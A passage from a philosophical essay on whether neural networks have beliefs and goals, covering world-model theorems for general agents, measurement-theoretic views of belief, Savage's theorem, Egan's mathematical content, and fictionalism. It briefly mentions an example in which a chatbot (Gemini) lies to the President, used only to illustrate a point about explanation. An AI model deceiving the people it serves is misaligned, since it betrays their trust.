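The best reply is that mathematicians have begun to prove that some agents must have something like beliefs. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its surroundings work. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

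They assume a world with finitely many states and fixed probabilities. The agent can see the states and move between them. It receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can require up to n steps in sequence, such as reaching one place and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

A slippery version of the corridor shows how the proof works. Suppose a step to the right from cell 5 succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. We ask the agent to attempt this step ten times, and to commit beforehand to succeeding either at most six times or more than six times. The probability of more than six successes is 65%, so a competent agent chooses that. If we raise the limit to seven, the probability of exceeding it drops to 38%, and the agent should choose "at most seven". An observer who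 knows nothing about the floor can infer from this switch that the step succeeds about 70% of the time.

For a transition with true probability P, the error in the observer's estimate is at most:

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, goals of 51 steps guarantee an error of at most 0.1, and goals of 5,001 steps guarantee an error of at most 0.01. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate needs goals of 101 steps to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need a world model.

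They also tried the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle hidden states by letting the observer restart the environment and query the agent again.

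*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average, and derives from this that it needs memory. Suppose an agent in the corridor sees the cheese before a screen hides it, then bets on which side the cheese will be when the screen lifts. If the cheese stays on the same side 80% of the time, an agent that remembers where it was can win 80% of its bets. If the agent has forgotten, its bets can't depend on where the cheese started, so when the cheese is equally likely to start on either side, it wins only half of them. That is 37.5% below the best possible rate, and any agent that falls short of the best rate by less than this must store some information about where the cheese was. Such a memory is much more like a belief than a habit of going right is.

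### How far the theorems help

These results come much closer to Euler's proof than anything earlier in the argument. They hold for every agent that is competent enough, whatever its weights and design, so Richens and colleagues prove that those details don't matter to their conclusion. They also identify a feature that does matter, since an agent needs a world model only when its goals extend beyond the next step. Nayebi adds a result that resembles universality. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers any distinction that the tests don't require, their memory states must match one to one. But the second condition is demanding, because a real network may store a lot that no test requires.

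The theorems also avoid the weakness of the flexible translations that researchers used to find an algorithm in networks with random weights. Richens and colleagues use one fixed procedure for all agents, and it guarantees accurate probabilities only when the agent is competent. They contrast this with older theorems about rational choice, which can be used to assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts purely at random. An observer still has to watch the agent to test its competence, but can do this on one set of tasks and use the recovered model to predict its choices in others.

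The difficulty is that the theorems explain why a competent agent must encode the probabilities of its world, but not why a particular network became competent, which depends on how it was trained. Lange draws a similar distinction about cicadas, insects that emerge at intervals of a prime number of years. Mathematics explains why cicadas with prime intervals tend to meet fewer periodic predators, but natural selection explains why cicadas have prime intervals, and that explanation is causal.

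Intentional explanation starts from what an agent believes and wants and explains what it does, whereas the theorems start from what the agent can do and deduce what it must encode. A valid deduction need not explain its conclusion. If three children each got seven strawberries and two were left over, we can deduce that their mother had 23, but this doesn't explain why she had 23. To explain an agent's action by its world model, we need to know that the agent used the model to choose the action. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown this.

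The theorem also recovers an approximation to the truth, so it is a poor guide to an agent's mistaken beliefs. To recover the agent's own view of the world, Richens and colleagues have to assume that the agent has a world model and acts almost optimally according to it. This assumption would beg the question against anyone who doubts that the agent has beliefs. Nayebi finds another gap. Agents that assign different probabilities can have the same best bets at even odds, so those bets don't show how strongly an agent expects something. Varying the odds does show this, much as varying the stakes did for Smolin and Wilder.

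The theorems are even less useful for identifying goals. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the third side of a triangle, with planning and inverse reinforcement learning as the other two. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a world model. Their theorem derives a world model from the agent's behaviour and its goals. The observer already knows these goals because the agent receives them as instructions, so the theorem can't identify a goal that a network acquired in training.

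The theorem therefore doesn't cover the original agent in the corridor, which isn't given a range of goals to pursue. *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, an explainer of a related paper, considers agents that maximise a single reward. Under its assumptions, an observer who starts with no knowledge of the world learns one bit per state from watching an optimal agent choose between two actions, or nine bits for nine cells. The explainer adds that this is far from showing that the agent has anything we might want to call a world model.

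## The comparison with numbers on a measuring scale

A defender of intentional explanation can also draw a more modest comparison with physics. When a physicist says that some water is at 20°C, the number 20 labels a physical state of the water, and that state makes the mercury rise in a thermometer. Philosophers call this use of mathematical objects *indexing*. Perhaps "it believes that the cheese is on the left" labels a state of a network in the same way. If so, a critic can't object that nobody has found a belief causing the network's outputs, because the number 20 doesn't cause the mercury to rise either.

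### What the label stands for

Paul Churchland suggested in 1979 that people ascribe beliefs much as they ascribe physical quantities, and Donald Davidson later endorsed a similar view. Davies (1999), in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, describes the view as saying that we pick out a psychological state by its place in a "measurement space", just as we pick out a temperature by its place on a scale. Matthews's *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* surveys theories of this kind, which also use comparisons with mass and length.

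The comparison casts doubt on the common view that a belief is a relation between a person and a proposition. "Ann weighs 60 kilograms" seems to relate Ann to the number 60, but her weight isn't a relation to that number, since she would weigh the same if everyone used pounds. Similarly, "Ann believes that it will rain" seems to relate Ann to a proposition, but her belief may not be a relation to that proposition. In *The measure of mind*, Matthews (1994) discusses how this analogy threatens the relational view and outlines an account of belief that doesn't rely on that view.

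In this comparison, the proposition corresponds to the number and the belief to the weight. Asking whether a network has beliefs is therefore like asking whether Ann has a weight, not whether the number 60 exists. A defender who uses the comparison still has to show that the network has the right kind of state to measure.

### What earns a scale its numbers

The numbers on football shirts label players, but we can't infer anything about the players from 10 being twice 5. Scientists who measure an attribute assume much more. Michell (1997) describes this as an assumption about the attribute itself. Lengths, for example, are structured so that any two stand in a ratio, and real numbers express those ratios.

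Two mathematical results can justify a scale. The first, a *representation theorem*, shows that if what people can observe meets certain conditions, some assignment of numbers fits the observations. For example, we can observe which of two rods is longer, and we can lay rods end to end and compare the combined lengths. One condition is that if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. Another is that adding equal rods to A and B doesn't change which is longer. Given these and a few further conditions, we can assign numbers so that longer rods get larger numbers and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers.

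A *uniqueness result* shows how much choice remains. Any two such scales of length differ only by a constant multiplier, as metres and feet do, so "twice as long" is true on one whenever it is true on the other. The everyday temperature scales leave more freedom:

°F = 1.8 × °C + 32

Water at 10, 20 and 40°C is at 50, 68 and 104°F. The second number is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" depends on the scale. The second rise in temperature is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10 degrees Celsius, and 36 against 18 degrees Fahrenheit). Linear conversions like this one preserve ratios of differences, so a claim about those ratios describes the water and doesn't depend on which of the two scales is used.

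### Two agents that make the same bets

Decision theorists have a representation theorem for belief and desire. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if someone's choices among gambles meet certain conditions, we can assign probabilities to states of the world and values to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. The conditions include ranking the gambles consistently and, when comparing two gambles, ignoring any results they have in common.

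The difficulty is that different probabilities and values can fit the same choices. To find an expected value, we multiply the probability of each state by the value of the outcome there and add up the results. A probability of 0.25 with a value of 4 contributes 1 to the total, and so does a probability of 0.5 with a value of 2. If the value of an outcome may depend on the state, we can therefore raise the probability and lower the value to match without changing any choice.

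Suppose a coin is under one of two cups, and an agent chooses among bets that pay some cheese if the coin is on the left and some if it is on the right. Here are two descriptions of the agent:

| Description | Probability of left | Value of a piece of cheese if left | Probability of right | Value of a piece of cheese if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.25 | 4 | 0.75 | 4/3 |
| Even | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

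In both descriptions, every piece of cheese that a bet offers adds 1 to the bet's expected value, whichever cup it depends on. Both agents therefore choose the bet that offers the most pieces in total, so we can't tell them apart by offering bets of this kind. Giving them evidence doesn't help either, because if they hear a clue that is four times as likely when the coin is on the left, and both update correctly, each will treat a piece of cheese on the left as worth four on the right.

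Davidson compared choosing between rival interpretations of a person to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison may be fair when two interpretations differ only in how they describe the same facts. But these two differ on whether the left cup is less likely than the right, whereas the colder of two objects is the same in Fahrenheit as in Celsius.

The descriptions also predict different results from an intervention. Suppose somebody changed the agent's values so that cheese was worth 2 wherever the coin was, and left its probabilities alone. An agent that fitted the lopsided description would then treat one piece on the right as worth three on the left, while an agent that fitted the even description would behave as before. The descriptions are rival hypotheses about the agent and can't both be true, whereas a temperature in Celsius and its equivalent in Fahrenheit can.

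### Assumptions that would settle the matter

The usual way to remove the freedom is to assume that each outcome has the same value in every state. Savage's theorem then yields a single set of probabilities. But choices can't confirm the assumption. The lopsided agent bets exactly as the even one does, so an observer who made the assumption would wrongly conclude that the lopsided agent thought the two cups equally likely.

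The assumption is often doubtful for trained networks. During training, the cheese was always at the right-hand end of the corridor, so a network might come to value cheese there more than cheese elsewhere. In Smith and colleagues' White House scene, Gemini may value an assurance to the President highly if the scene is fiction and hardly at all if it is real. Its reply could then reflect either confidence that it is writing fiction or a strong preference for writing fiction well.

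Another solution is to fix the probabilities in some other way. Smolin and Wilder did so by assuming that the probabilities a model states match its beliefs on average. Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent's model gives correct probabilities in its training environment, which would also fix them, but only for that environment. Researchers can instead set the values by stating the stakes in a prompt, which works as long as the model adopts those values. Each of these assumptions may be reasonable in a particular case, but each is a claim about the network that needs its own evidence.

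The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents' choices come closest to a proper scale. The odds of choosing one object over another fix the differences between scores, and adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so only the zero point is arbitrary. On the Celsius scale, the size of the unit is arbitrary too. However, the scores measure the tendency to choose an object, and nobody has tried to divide that tendency into a belief and a desire.

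### Adding machines and buried treasure

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Frances Egan gives a different account of what such labels are for. She starts with a machine whose physical states we can pair with numbers. Entering the state paired with *n* and then the state paired with *m* always causes the machine to enter the state paired with *n* + *m*. The machine therefore computes addition, and the numbers are its *mathematical content*.

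Egan applies this to a theory of how people reach for objects, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target to get the movement the hand needs to make. A sailor who knew the distance and direction from his home port to his ship, and from the port to buried treasure, could set his course by the same subtraction. The mathematical content is the same in both cases, since the inputs represent positions as vectors and the output represents their difference. A theorist who adds that the brain's states represent a hand and a cup is ascribing *cognitive content*.

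Egan treats cognitive content as an "intentional gloss" that helps people see how the subtraction enables someone to pick up a cup. On her account, the theory itself consists of the function, the way the brain computes it, and general facts about the environment that explain why computing it leads to success.

Egan illustrates the difference with an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua. On Earth, its states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism vary with shadows, which also helps its owner see. An author who wants to sell one textbook on both planets has to write that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers both edges and shadows. Readers on Earth dislike the new edition because they wanted to know how people see edges. She concludes that the choice of cognitive content depends partly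 on what a particular audience wants explained.

The same treatment applies to the agent in the corridor. If it always heads for the cheese, its network computes the sign of *c* − *a*, where *c* is the cheese's cell and *a* is the agent's. A negative result means a step to the left. If engineers supplied the position of a fire instead of the cheese's, the same network would walk the agent into the fire. The function and the wiring explain both cases, while "it wants the cheese" fits only the first.

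This is awkward for anyone who defends intentional explanations on the grounds that they apply widely, but explaining a network by the function it computes also has limits. A network that finds the cheese from camera images computes a different function, because its inputs are pixels. "It wants the cheese" could be true of both networks, so the intentional explanation is more general than the function in one respect and less general in another.

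### Logic gates, presidents and altered pictures

Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, objects that mathematical content isn't definite enough for the role Egan gives it. Imagine a component that takes two signals, each either @ or #, and outputs @ if both inputs are @ and # otherwise. If @ means "true", the component computes "and". If @ means "false", it computes "or", since the output is false only when both inputs are false. Connecting the component to others doesn't settle which it computes, because we can swap the labels throughout the device. Similarly, a machine that adds numbers from 1 to 9 also computes a function on American presidents, which takes Jackson (the 7th) and Harrison (the 9th) to Lincoln (the 16th).

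This lack of uniqueness is milder than the one for belief and desire. Both descriptions of the component predict the same signals for every input, and they would still agree if somebody rewired it. So swapping the labels is much more like changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit. This is a problem only for someone who insists that @ really represents one of the two truth values.

Egan's more recent work doesn't insist on this. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan sees little point in asking whether a system's states really represent particular vectors. The mathematical description is justified if it captures the causal organisation behind the ability the theorist wants to explain. This works as a reply to the charge of indeterminacy, although Egan doesn't address it to Facchin. It also implies that mathematical content is a label people adopt because it is useful, and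 that the causal organisation explains the ability.

Facchin's other objection concerns neural networks that classify images. Changing a picture slightly, sometimes by a single pixel, can make such a network misclassify it with great confidence, although people see no difference. This discovery surprised researchers, even though they already knew what function the networks computed. Networks with different weights and designs also tend to misclassify the same altered picture. Facchin argues that mathematical content can't explain this pattern, because networks that make the same mistake differ in their mathematical content.

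He adds that the explanations researchers have proposed rely on cognitive content. Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people altered pictures and asked them to guess the machine's label. The participants did much better than chance, which suggested to the experimenters that networks fail to distinguish looking *like* a tiger, as a plush toy might, from appearing to *be* one. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks rely on features of pictures that do help predict the right label but that small alterations can disrupt.

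Egan doesn't discuss these cases in her blog summary, but her earlier paper suggests an answer. She says there that a mathematical description deepens our understanding of a system when it identifies a function we already understand, such as vector subtraction. Researchers can calculate what an image classifier will output, but they don't understand the function it computes the way they understand vector subtraction. Their surprise may therefore show only that they lacked a good mathematical description. Ilyas and colleagues also define their features mathematically. Facchin points out that their definition relies on a human sense of which pictures are similar, but that is a fact about people and doesn't show that the network represents anything.

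### Whether we should believe in what we need

Someone who claims that a network really has beliefs, and not just that "belief" is a useful label, needs a further argument. Philosophers of mathematics have one that might work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) presents Alan Baker's version of the *indispensability argument*, according to which we ought to believe in any entity that plays an indispensable explanatory role in our best scientific theories. Baker argues that mathematical objects play such a role, for example when biologists use prime numbers to explain the life cycles of cicadas, so we ought to believe in them. By the same reasoning, we would have reason to believe that a network has beliefs and goals if the best explanation of its behaviour required them.

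This argument fits poorly with the comparison to temperature. Joseph Melia objected that someone can use numbers to work out that there are more apples than pears, and then add that he doesn't believe in numbers. Mark Colyvan replied that nobody can coherently add this when the numbers themselves provide the explanation. On the indexing view, numbers only pick out physical features, and those features provide the explanation. A defender therefore can't claim both that beliefs are mere labels, as numbers are on this view, and that their role in explanations is a reason to think they exist.

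List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, avoids the conflict by comparing agency with gravity. He mainly asks whether an AI system could be free, and one of his conditions is that it acts on beliefs and desires. We believe gravity exists because it explains so much. Similarly, List argues, if treating a system as an agent explains it well, and especially if no other explanation will do, we have evidence that it is one. Unlike Dennett, he treats explanatory success as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. In his example, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to.

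List doesn't extend this to every machine. We can describe a simple chess computer as choosing the move that scores best, or as following a fixed rule that takes each position on the board to the next. He notes that the rule may still implicitly include the goal if we can state it only by mentioning the score. We can also describe a thermostat as a mechanical device. Because these descriptions explain the behaviour equally well, List sees no need to call either machine an agent. He would be willing to treat an AI system as he treats people if it were so complex that explaining it without beliefs and goals was "practically infeasible".

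Even if explaining a network's behaviour by tracing its weights is impractical, though, that is weak evidence for an intentional explanation. Tracing the weights was impractical for the robot arm too, yet the explanation that it wanted to follow the instruction did worse than the simpler one that the instruction selected a familiar task. An intentional explanation therefore has to be compared with simpler alternatives like this as well as with the full computation. The comparison with gravity is also imperfect, because physicists have no complete account of the planets' orbits that leaves gravity out, whereas a network's weights and inputs determine its outputs.

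The comparison with numbers breaks down in a way that favours the defender of goals and beliefs. Mark Steiner doubted that any explanatory argument could establish that numbers exist, because we can't describe the world without them and so can't compare explanations that use numbers with explanations that don't. Sorin Bangu raises a related objection to the cicada example, because the fact to be explained, that cicada life cycles last a prime number of years, is already mathematical. With a network, we can usually make the comparison. "The agent stepped left" doesn't mention beliefs or goals, so we can compare explanations of it that use them with explanations that don't. But "The chatbot lied to the President" already attributes a belief and an intention to the chatbot, so an argument that starts from this description assumes what it is supposed to show.

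### Treating the beliefs as fiction

Even if talk of numbers is indispensable, we might not have to believe it. Fictionalists about mathematics compare it to a story that is useful whether or not it is true. Mary Leng, for example, accepts that mathematics helps to explain physical facts. But she thinks an explanation needs only that its conclusion follows from the mathematical assumptions and that those assumptions are true when read as claims about the physical system. The proof about the bridges of Königsberg would then work because the town had the layout the proof assumes, whether or not any abstract objects exist.

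Some philosophers say the same about minds. Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, defends the view that the mind as an inner world of representations is "merely a useful fiction". Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, considers a version for cognitive science, which is meant to let scientists keep talking about representations without having to explain how a physical state can be about something. Sprevak argues that this version faces two serious objections. The first is that it still needs that explanation, and the second is that fictional representations can't explain what cognitive science needs them to explain. Downey (2018), in *Predictive processing and the representation wars*, denies that there are such representations and claims to have the beginnings of an answer to Sprevak's worry about explanation.

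Drayson (2021) argues in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states* that the case for fictionalism is also weaker for minds than for mathematics. Numbers have no location and no effects, so it is hard to see how anyone could know about them, but beliefs don't raise this problem. The usual doubts about beliefs come from the discovery that brains may lack sentence-like computational states, which matters only if beliefs have to be such states. Although nobody proposes to give up "2 + 2 = 4", we could stop talking about beliefs if it turned out that there were none, as scientists stopped talking about caloric fluid, which people once took heat to be.

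The doubts are easier to motivate for networks, because it is less clear that they have beliefs of any sort. But engineers could also give up talk of goals and beliefs much more easily than they could give up arithmetic, so a fictionalist has to explain why they should keep a story that isn't true instead of replacing it.

A fictionalist also has to explain why the story works. Leng can point to the bridges, which really have the structure the mathematics describes. A fictionalist about the agent in the corridor could point to a state of the network that tracks which side the cheese is on and determines the agent's step, but that state would do most of what people expected the belief to do. If there is no such state, it is unclear why the story should keep predicting the agent's steps in new situations.

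Unlike numbers, beliefs are supposed to have effects, so an experimenter can look for one by swapping activations between runs. Some philosophers of neuroscience argue that observing and manipulating representations gives scientists a reason to believe in them that doesn't depend on theory. Drayson disputes this in a later paper. A successful swap in the corridor would show that something in the network makes the difference between a step left and a step right. To conclude that it is a belief about the cheese, the experimenter would still need a theory of what makes a state a representation, such as the one Geiger and colleagues take from Harding.
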